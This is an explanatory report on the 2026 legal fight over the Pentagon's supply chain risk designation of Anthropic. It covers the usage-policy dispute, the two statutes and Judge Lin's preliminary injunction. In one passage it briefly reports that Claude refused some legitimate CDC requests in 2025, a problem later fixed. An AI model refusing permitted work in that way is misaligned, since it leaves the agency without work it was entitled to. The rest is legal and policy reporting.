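# The March 2026 injunction against the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic

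## What did the government do to Anthropic, and why?

On 26 March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the US government from treating the AI company Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" and from banning its products across federal agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) suspended three measures while the lawsuit continued: an order by President Trump to every federal agency, an order by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to the military and its contractors, and a formal designation that Hegseth signed a few days later.

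The measures grew out of a contract dispute. Anthropic supplied its AI model, Claude, to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War). The company wanted to prohibit its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon wanted terms that allowed every lawful use. Both sides agree that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and buy from another supplier. The lawsuit concerns what the government did beyond that.

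### Anthropic's work for the military

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh safety and social effects alongside profit. In March 2023 it launched Claude, a large language model. Such models learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to answer questions, write computer code or, with access to other software, carry out whole tasks with little supervision. They can produce false statements that sound confident, and they can give different answers to the same question because they draw each answer from a range of probable ones.

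Lin recounted the history of the government's relationship with Anthropic in the 43-page opinion behind the injunction, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the military. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a family of models Anthropic built for national security customers. Claude Gov can analyze Top Secret documents, and it refuses fewer military requests than the civilian version.

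The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, cleared Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified cloud work. A month later the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received agreements with the same ceiling. In August the GSA arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government. Anthropic told the court, citing press reports, that by early 2026 Claude was the only leading AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

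Anthropic's witnesses testified that in all this time no official had raised a security concern with them, and the government offered no contrary evidence. Its lawyers later cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin addressed the refusals in her final ruling in August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She wrote that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and that nothing in the record suggested anyone at the agency suspected malice.

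### The two restrictions and the reasons for them

Every Anthropic customer accepts a usage policy. The military's version was looser than the civilian one, and by January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court noted in its August ruling that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

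Anthropic objected to using Claude for autonomous killing because it thought the model was too error-prone for a task where a mistake could kill the wrong people. The company had never trained or tested Claude to wage lethal warfare without human oversight. It did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine were vital, and that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense." He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models reliable enough, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

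Anthropic made two arguments about surveillance. The first was again about error, since Claude might collect far more information about people than its user intended and so break privacy law by accident. The second assumed that the model works well. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but a capable AI could automatically combine them into a picture of each person's life, across the whole population. A better model would weaken the first argument and strengthen the second. The second argument also implies that the law permits too much, which partly explains why the Pentagon objected to hearing it from a supplier.

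### Why the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses"

Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race in which speed wins. He wanted soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people want from it). Under a heading that dismissed "utopian idealism", he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave his procurement chief 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

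The memorandum applied to all suppliers and did not name Anthropic. In a speech at SpaceX the same month, Hegseth dismissed AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Press coverage connected the remark to the talks with Anthropic.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic, gave the fullest public defense of the policy, based partly on democratic authority. He told reporters in February that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, and that a company should not "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*. In his view, existing law already covered surveillance, and the department's own rules already covered autonomous weapons.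 He said the Pentagon wanted guardrails, as long as they suited military work.

His other reason was practical. Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, read the contracts and found the terms too restrictive. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* summarizes an early March podcast in which he described then putting scenarios to the company, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond, or a swarm of drones heading for a target. He said Anthropic offered an exception for each, but he concluded that exceptions would not be enough because he could not foresee everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He also wanted a steady supplier that was "not going to wig out in the middle."

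The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied on 26 February that the department wanted to do either of the forbidden things. He said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two restrictions could still have limited the military, because Michael's examples come close to both. He spoke of a laser that shoots down drones autonomously over a sleeping base, and he complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people." Buying or gathering public data in bulk can be legal, so Parnell may not have counted it as mass surveillance, though Amodei plainly did.

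### From the first talks to the ultimatum

The negotiations began in the autumn of 2025 over GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy there and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Before the end of the year, the Pentagon extended the demand to every present and future use of Claude.

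Michael and Amodei traded emails and draft contract language from 4 December until early March. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on the first day that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the restrictions. He later called this a claim to an "approval role" in military operations. Anthropic denied ever seeking one and said it had proposed contract wording that disclaimed any such power. The two accounts may describe the same conversation, because an offer to waive a restriction on request looks flexible to the company making it but like a veto to a commander with 90 seconds to act.

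On 15 January Amodei set out Anthropic's proposed guardrails in detail and wrote that they came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. He also told Michael more than once that Anthropic would help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that by mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four AI companies for the same terms and losing patience with Anthropic, which was holding out. Michael later said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed. Officials sent mixed signals about what would happen to Anthropic. The company's complaint quotes a 16 February news report in which one official said the department would "make sure they pay a price" for forcing its hand. On 19 February, Michael was still calling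 Anthropic one of America's "national champions" in AI.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them and who would never hold a veto over it. He said nothing about the model being insecure. He gave Anthropic three days, until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses", although his own January memorandum had allowed the department six months to rewrite its contracts. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private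 industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei called the threats to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act "inherently contradictory", since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it. A government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and that might even be a reason for alarm. But the Act would have kept Claude running in military systems while unwilling people built and maintained it. An official who feared that those people might sabotage the model would be unlikely to choose that remedy.

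The Pentagon sent new contract language that week, but Anthropic said it "made virtually no progress" on the two points (ClickOrlando, 2026). On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused. He wrote that military decisions belong to the government and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He again offered a smooth handover. Michael responded on X the same day, accusing Amodei of lying and having a "God-complex", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

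### The three actions

At 3:47 p.m. Eastern time on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology," and that the government "will not do business with them again." He accused the company of trying to force the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase Claude out, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help.

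The order reached agencies that have nothing to do with weapons or surveillance. In the district court's March opinion, Lin gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer use Claude to design its website. Agencies acted at once. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models that Friday, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it, and on Monday the Treasury announced that it was ending all use. The Pentagon, which had six months to stop, kept using Anthropic's tools. Anthropic's complaint cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the military used them in air strikes on Iran within hours of the ban.

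**The Hegseth Directive.** Hegseth posted on X at 5:14 p.m., about 15 minutes after his deadline expired. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." He called his decision final, but said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

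This order affected private companies, even in work unrelated to the military. Lin gave the example of a firm that runs its customer service chatbot on Claude. Under the post's wording, that firm could no longer be a defense contractor. Hegseth did not define "partner" or "commercial activity", and neither he nor Trump cited a law authorizing these orders.

The government later disowned much of what Hegseth had written. At a hearing on 24 March, its lawyer told Lin that the ban on commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all," and that the Pentagon did not intend to drop contractors over unrelated business with Anthropic. When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced the ban, the lawyer replied, "I don't know." But the government would not agree to a court order against enforcing it, so a contractor who read the post in early March could not safely ignore it.

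Talks went on for several days after the two posts. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." At 8:48 that evening, Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, both dated 3 March, designating it a supply chain risk. One relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("Section 3252"), a law meant to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military information systems. The other relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713 ("Section 4713"), a separate procurement security law. Lin's case covered only the Section 3252 designation. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company ever to have received such a label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

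As written, the Section 3252 designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from supplying "covered systems", meaning the Pentagon's national security information systems, either directly or as a subcontractor. The government's lawyer agreed in court that contractors could still use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for those systems, and could use Claude freely in their other work. Amodei (2026) read the letter the same way in *Where things stand with the Department of War* on 5 March, and assured customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected.

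The Pentagon's chief information officer seems to have read it more broadly. In a memorandum sent that day, the officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks within 180 days, with no exception for systems outside national security work, and to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with the defense industry.

The only reasons the letter gave were that the designation was necessary and that no milder measure would do. Publicly, the Pentagon said that a supplier who limited lawful uses of an important tool was trying to "insert itself into the chain of command," as Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* reported. In a four-page internal memorandum, Michael also raised the fear that Anthropic might tamper with Claude. Anthropic saw the memorandum only after it had sued.

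### Two lawsuits

On 9 March, Anthropic filed suit in San Francisco against 18 federal bodies, from the Pentagon to the National Endowment for the Arts, and the heads of 17 of them. It claimed that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its views on AI safety, had denied it due process, and had acted without authority from Congress. It also argued that the designation broke both Section 3252 and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or unreasoned agency decisions. It asked the court to halt all three actions immediately. The same day, it challenged the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It needed two suits because Congress let only the D.C. Circuit review Section 4713 designations, while challenges to the other measures belonged in an ordinary trial court.

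## What does the law mean by a supply chain risk?

Hegseth's two letters relied on two laws. Each lets officials exclude a supplier from certain government purchases because someone might use its products to sabotage or spy on government systems. Congress passed the laws almost eight years apart. They cover different purchases, give the company different rights and send its legal challenges to different courts.

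### Counterfeit parts and malicious code

The older law arose from concerns about the global trade in electronics. In December 2009 the defense secretary reported to Congress that the globalization of the information technology industry had made the Pentagon more vulnerable to attack, because suppliers could introduce counterfeit or malicious code into critical systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee agreed in a 2010 report, which is reprinted in Wifcon's *Requirements for Information Relating to Supply Chain Risk*, a page on a federal contracting website. The committee adopted the Pentagon's definition of the risk and proposed letting the Pentagon exclude suppliers from systems used for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons.

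The committee's draft left each exclusion to the "sole discretion" of the official in charge. House and Senate negotiators tightened this by requiring the Pentagon to get an assessment from its intelligence chief, find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and explain itself to Congress. President Obama signed the final version on 7 January 2011. Arnold & Porter's client advisory that month, *Congress Expands Department of Defense Authority to Exclude Companies* (2011), described the danger as a company in the supply chain that "could sabotage the operation of the system." Congress first granted the power for only three years. In 2018 it wrote the power into the permanent code with no end date, and a later renumbering made it Section 3252.

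The Pentagon's internal instruction *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2012) described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Officials were to buy custom military chips from accredited makers, test software for hidden functions and ask the Defense Intelligence Agency about the suppliers of critical components. Excluding a supplier was one of many options. In 2024 the Pentagon replaced the instruction with a new version under the same title, which came partly from the research and engineering office that Emil Michael now runs.

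### What Section 3252 covers

The U.S. Code's current *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a covered system at any stage from design to maintenance. The adversary's aim must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system.

The word "may" lets officials act before anyone has sabotaged anything. They still need a plausible attacker and a hostile act that the attacker might commit. A product that simply fails would not fit the definition, however much damage it did.

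Congress did not define "adversary". In its March opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited the 2012 instruction and concluded that the label is aimed principally at foreign intelligence agencies, terrorists and other hostile actors. That is a natural reading given the history, but the text does not limit the law to foreigners. The excluded company need not be the adversary. Foreign spies could infiltrate an honest manufacturer, for example, and the Pentagon could reduce the risk by buying elsewhere. But the government treated Anthropic itself as the possible saboteur, and the two sides disputed whether the definition allowed that.

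The law protects only covered systems, which include information systems for intelligence work, command of forces and weapons. It also applies to "covered items of supply", which are information technology that the Pentagon buys for inclusion in such a system and that could endanger it if someone tampered with them. The district court pointed out that Pentagon regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract. Office software that a contractor uses would normally fall outside the law, even if the contractor builds missiles.

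The defense secretary and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can exclude a supplier that fails a security qualification or whose bid scores too low on supply chain risk. They can also refuse to let a contractor hire a particular subcontractor, or tell a contractor for a covered system to leave one out. Each decision is made within a particular purchase, and the bidding terms or the contract must already address supply chain risk.

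Before excluding anyone, the Pentagon has to take four steps:

1. The secretary consults procurement officials or other relevant officials in the department.
2. The under secretary for intelligence assesses the risk.
3. The secretary makes a written finding that national security requires the exclusion as a way to reduce the risk, and that no milder measure is reasonably available.
4. The secretary notifies the relevant committees of Congress, summarizes the risk assessment, and explains which milder measures officials considered and why those would not do.

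Until December 2024, the statute required the intelligence assessment, along with a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer that the risk was "significant". Congress then replaced those requirements with the general duty to consult, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The notice to Congress must still summarize a risk assessment, but the statute no longer specifies who has to write it. The district court found that the Pentagon's own regulations still assign the job to the intelligence under secretary, which preserves one of the main checks from 2011.

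### How the government normally drops a contractor

Section 3252 is unusual in not requiring the government to warn a company before excluding it. In most circumstances, a contractor facing suspension or debarment, which is a longer ban, is entitled to advance notice and a formal chance to object. Lin suggested in her March opinion that the rules differ because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights under the US Constitution. Secrecy was probably another reason. Congress also let the secretary withhold the basis for an exclusion when disclosing it would be more dangerous than withholding it. If the secretary does so, a losing bidder cannot challenge the exclusion through a bid protest, the usual procedure for disputing a contract award.

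Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April, quotes that court's 1989 ruling that agencies may debar a company only to protect the government's interests as a buyer, never as punishment.

Agencies also have less severe options, several of which Anthropic listed in its brief. An agency can end a contract in the government's interest without proving fault. It can also cancel for breach, order changes within the contract's scope, or negotiate with a main contractor to remove a subcontractor. It can refuse new contracts to a company that it finds lacking in integrity or otherwise not "responsible", meaning fit to do government work.

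The list matters because both statutes allow exclusion only when no less intrusive measure is available. If the Pentagon only dislikes a supplier's terms, it can solve the problem by ending the contract. A real threat of sabotage might require more, because canceling Anthropic's own agreement would not remove Claude from other contractors' products. The case for exclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the threat is real.

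### Section 4713, the broader law

Congress passed the second law, the *SECURE Technology Act*, in December 2018, after scares about three foreign companies. Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, had alleged ties to Russian intelligence. Huawei and ZTE are Chinese telecommunications companies whose equipment the Chinese government had used "for nefarious purposes", according to a Senate report that Anthropic cites. The act extended supply chain powers beyond the Pentagon to the rest of the executive branch. Its Section 4713 lets an individual agency exclude a supplier from its own purchases.

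| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible attacker | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the law protects | National security systems and the technology bought for them | Almost any information technology an agency buys |
| Who holds the power | The defense secretary and the three military service secretaries | The head of any executive agency |
| Warning to the company | None required | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
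| Where the company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| End date | None | 31 December 2033 |

The most striking difference is that Section 4713 does not require the attacker to be an adversary. It also adds data theft to the list of dangers and uses "otherwise manipulate" in place of Section 3252's "otherwise subvert".

Anthropic argued that the definition still covers only covert, hostile acts by "anti-American actors". The statute does not use that phrase, and "any person" seems to rule it out as a formal requirement. The statute's verbs gave the company a better argument. Sabotaging something or "maliciously" adding a function to it is hostile whoever does it. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and on that reading "otherwise manipulate" would mean something close to sabotage.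 The Pentagon could answer that manipulation ordinarily means controlling how something works, which a supplier could do with good intentions. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation in September.

Another provision bars agencies from excluding a qualified supplier under Section 4713 "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership", which suggests that Congress may not have been thinking only of foreigners. The law contains no exemption for American companies, and officials have to identify a risk of sabotage or manipulation whatever the supplier's nationality.

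### How far Section 4713 reaches

The law covers cloud services, telecommunications, software, and any device that contains information technology, even incidentally. An agency can use it for an ordinary office network that has no connection to intelligence or weapons. The agency can also declare the supplier not "responsible", which Section 3252 does not provide for. The agency's written decision must state whether it applies to one purchase or to a class of purchases. Hegseth's notice to Anthropic applied to all such purchases at the Pentagon.

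The difference also affects contractors. Four technology trade associations that supported Anthropic explained in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that federal regulations put supply chain clauses into nearly every government contract, and that a Section 4713 order applies to anything a company uses in performing the contract in question. The Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit on 19 March that its contractors could not use Anthropic's products while working on its contracts. A software company with Pentagon work could therefore have been free to use Claude Code under the Section 3252 designation but forbidden to use it under the Section 4713 designation.

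### Notice, urgency and review

Congress balanced Section 4713's wider reach with more procedure. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend action and find a "significant" risk. The agency then tells the company about the recommendation and, as far as national security allows, the information behind it. The company has 30 days to argue against the recommendation. The head of the agency must consider the company's response and consult the chief information security officer before making written findings similar to those in Section 3252. The agency must also send Congress an explanation and review its decisions every year.

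The law makes an exception when the head of the agency decides that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The agency can then exclude the company first and notify it later, but it may delay the notice only "to the extent necessary". As soon as practicable, it must still send the notice, consider the company's response and change the decision if appropriate. Hegseth relied on this exception. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, keeps the 2018 procedure and extends the law's original five-year term to the end of 2033.

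A company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit against a Section 4713 exclusion, and only the Supreme Court can review that court's decision. The judges can strike down an exclusion that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's powers, procedurally defective or not backed by substantial support in the record. The government can show them classified evidence that the company never sees. Section 3252 has no special review procedure like this, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

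### What neither law allows

Section 3252 lets the defense secretary keep a subcontractor out of work on covered systems, and Section 4713 lets him keep one out of a wider range of government work. Neither statute gives him any control over private business that has nothing to do with government contracts, such as a defense contractor's customer service chatbot. According to the March opinion, the government's lawyer agreed that he knew of no statute that authorized Hegseth's ban on such business.

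The defense secretary also cannot use Section 3252 or Section 4713 to ban a supplier from other departments. The district court made this point about Section 3252, and Section 4713 gives each agency head power over that agency's own purchases.

The 2018 act does allow a government-wide ban, but the process goes through an interagency body called the Federal Acquisition Security Council. The council can recommend that agencies stop buying a product or remove it from their systems, and the company again has 30 days to respond. The homeland security secretary, the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence then decide whether to issue orders for their own parts of the government. A government-wide ban needs orders from all three. In his post of 27 February, Trump mentioned neither the act nor the council.

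### Had the government used these powers before?

Lin wrote in March that the government had never applied the Section 3252 label to a domestic company. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that, to its knowledge, no agency had ever designated anyone under Section 4713. It knew of one use of the 2018 act that includes Section 4713, against a Russian-backed Swiss company that the Kremlin had praised for doing "a lot for" Russia.

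The better-known bans on foreign technology used powers other than Section 4713, and the ban on Kaspersky's products came before that section existed. The Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove the products in 2017, and Congress then put the order into law, according to *Cyber Supply Chain Risk Management*, a briefing paper from June 2018.

Lin's statement and Anthropic's are consistent with the public record, but an outsider cannot prove that no American company had ever faced such a designation. The Pentagon can classify its findings under Section 3252, withhold its reasons and notify other agencies in confidence. A supplier that quietly lost a subcontract might have had little reason to publicize the loss.

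## What did the injunction order, and why before a full ruling?

Judge Lin issued a three-page order alongside her opinion of 26 March. It required seventeen agencies and their heads to stop carrying out Trump's ban. The Pentagon and Hegseth also had to stop enforcing Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. The order did not require anyone to buy or use Claude.

### What the order stopped

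The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred all 17 agencies from "implementing, applying, or enforcing in any manner" the Presidential Directive, Trump's post of 27 February. It also barred them from enforcing their own decisions that followed from the directive, such as the Treasury's decision to end all use of Claude, and from issuing or keeping in place instructions to staff or contractors that put the ban into effect. A catch-all clause covered any other step that would further the ban's purposes.

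The list included the Pentagon, the GSA and the departments of State, the Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services, as well as smaller bodies such as NASA, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the National Endowment for the Arts. Anthropic had to justify including each one. It gave the court evidence that every agency used Claude directly or through another company, had said it would stop using Claude, or helped other agencies get access. The list left out departments that Anthropic had not sued, such as Agriculture and Labor, although Trump had addressed his post to every agency.

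Anthropic had not sued Trump himself, but it wanted the order to also restrain the Executive Office of the President, which houses his staff and advisers, because of "its likely role in carrying out" the ban. Lin refused because nothing in the record showed that the office had done anything to carry out the ban. The office still could not help an agency get around the order, which applied to anyone acting together with the agencies.

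Under the same prohibitions, the Pentagon and Hegseth also could not enforce the Hegseth Directive, including its ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, or the Section 3252 designation.

Lin also suspended both of those measures under 5 U.S.C. § 705, a provision of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets a court postpone an agency action while reviewing it. The suspension mattered because an injunction restrains particular people, and the military's contractors were not parties to the case. With the designation suspended, contractors had no Section 3252 exclusion to obey. Lin did not use § 705 to suspend Trump's post. She gave no reason, but the act covers only agencies, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency.

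### What the order left the government free to do

Lin wrote that she was restoring the situation of 27 February, before Trump and Hegseth posted. The government could still take any lawful step it could have taken then. The Pentagon could stop using Claude and move to other AI suppliers, as long as it followed the usual regulations, statutes and constitutional rules.

Civilian agencies could also let a Claude subscription lapse because a rival product was cheaper, but not because Trump had told them to. Outsiders would often struggle to tell which reason was behind a decision, so an agency that wanted to please the White House had some room to drop Claude quietly. The Section 4713 designation, which Lin had no power to review, also remained in force.

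The defendants had until 6 April to describe what they had done to comply and to certify that they were complying. Lin delayed the whole order for seven days so that the government could ask an appeals court for an emergency stay, and Anthropic did not object. Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon, called the decision "a disgrace" on X that night and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

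### Seventeen days from complaint to ruling

When Anthropic sued on 9 March, it also filed a motion, with declarations from five of its executives, for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that normally lasts only a couple of weeks. Failing that, it asked for a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. Lin held a 21-minute video conference with the lawyers the next day. She treated the request as one for a preliminary injunction so that the government would have time to respond and she would have a fuller record to rule on.

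The government filed its opposition on 17 March and attached Michael's memorandum, which Anthropic had not seen before. Anthropic answered three days later with two more declarations. The government had until the morning of the hearing to rebut them, and submitted another declaration from Michael.

The hearing began at 1:30 p.m. on 24 March. Lin doubted that the measures were "tailored to the stated national security concern," S&P Global reported. She added, "It looks like an attempt to cripple Anthropic." After the hearing, she let Anthropic file its evidence on which agencies used Claude and gave the government 24 hours to respond. She ruled on 26 March.

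### The test for an early order

A judge who grants a preliminary injunction restrains one side before anyone has proved a case, so courts treat it as an extraordinary remedy. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in 2008 in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a dispute about whales and naval sonar training that the Navy won. The company asking for the order must show four things:

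1. It is likely to win the case.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favors it.
4. The order would serve the public interest.

When the government is the opponent, courts weigh hardship and the public interest together, because the government's interest is supposed to be the public's.

Lin found that Anthropic was likely to win on its First Amendment, due process and Administrative Procedure Act claims. These were predictions based on an early record, and she did not issue final rulings on the claims until August.

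### The harm to Anthropic

Harm is "irreparable" if a later court victory would not make up for it. Under the precedents that bind Lin's court, losing a constitutional right counts as irreparable harm in itself. Her finding that the government had probably violated two of Anthropic's constitutional rights therefore largely met this part of the test. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary company from speaking out.

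Lost revenue usually does not count as irreparable harm, because the losing party can repay it. But the federal government is immune from most claims for damages. Its lawyers suggested that Anthropic could sue for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. Lin replied that Anthropic was challenging policies that shut it out of government work, not enforcing a contract, and could not recover money there for such a challenge.

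The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also relied on evidence of commercial damage in the first days after the two posts:

- Three deals worth more than $180 million in total fell apart when they were close to signing.
- Three customers that were government contractors ended their contracts or received government instructions to do so.
- More than one hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them.
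- A partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Other customers shortened or reduced their contracts, and some prospective partners demanded the right to terminate at will. Law firms were telling government contractors to check where they used Claude and prepare replacements.

Anthropic had much more to lose. It had expected several hundred million dollars of recurring public sector revenue in 2026, and billions over five years. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the measures could reduce its total 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars, depending on how broadly customers interpreted them.

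All these figures came from Anthropic executives, who had an interest in showing serious damage. Lin called the evidence "concrete, non-speculative", and her opinion includes no competing estimate from the government. The reported cancellations are stronger evidence than Rao's projection, which covers a very wide range because it depends on guesses about how customers would behave.

On 6 April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that more than 1,000 businesses were spending at least $1 million a year on Anthropic's tools, up from 500 at the end of February. That number also came from Anthropic. The growth does not contradict the lost deals, because a company can lose government work while the rest of its business grows quickly. But it does make Lin's statement that the measures "would cripple Anthropic" look doubtful as a description of March. The statement is more plausible as a prediction of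 what would have happened if the Pentagon had enforced Hegseth's ban on its contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

Lin concluded that the danger was still immediate because the government, though it had disowned that ban, would not accept an order against enforcing it. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said at the hearing that more than 13 million people had read Hegseth's post and that the government had taken 25 days to say the post had no legal effect.

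### The government's side of the balance

The main harm the government claimed was the risk that a "hostile and untrustworthy corporate owner" would sabotage an AI model in national security systems. Its lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told Lin that Anthropic had destroyed the Pentagon's trust during the negotiations and might manipulate a future software update to interfere with military operations. Lin asked why a supplier's questions should make anyone suspect that it might "build in a kill switch." Hamilton conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, though he said an audit was under way.

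Lin answered in her ruling that the injunction did not require the government to keep Claude on its national security systems. If the Pentagon feared sabotage, it could remove the model. This answer is strong for systems the Pentagon runs itself but weaker for products in which other companies have embedded Claude, because the Pentagon would have to find those products and negotiate changes contract by contract. The government's argument would have been stronger if it had shown that these ordinary methods were too slow, but it already planned to take six months to remove Claude.

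The government also argued that the public suffers when a court stops officials from carrying out laws that Congress passed. Lin replied that the public has a strong interest in officials obeying those laws, and that the government "cannot suffer harm from an injunction that merely ends an unlawful practice." That reply works only if the practice is unlawful, so this part of her balancing largely depended on her view of the merits.

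The last dispute was over a bond. A party that wins a preliminary injunction may have to post one to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. The government asked for a bond, arguing that the order might make it spend money on "unneeded and unwanted uses of Anthropic's technology." Lin repeated that the order did not require anyone to buy anything. She found no evidence that it would cost the government money and set the bond at $100.

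### Who else wrote to the court

An amicus brief lets someone outside a case give the judge information or arguments. In *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs*, Lin (2026) accepted the first five on 12 March and invited more, with deadlines of 13 March for Anthropic's supporters and 17 March for the government's. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket shows briefs from twelve individuals or groups by 13 March, including the Abolitionist Law Center, which supported neither party. Lin's opinion cites no brief supporting the government.

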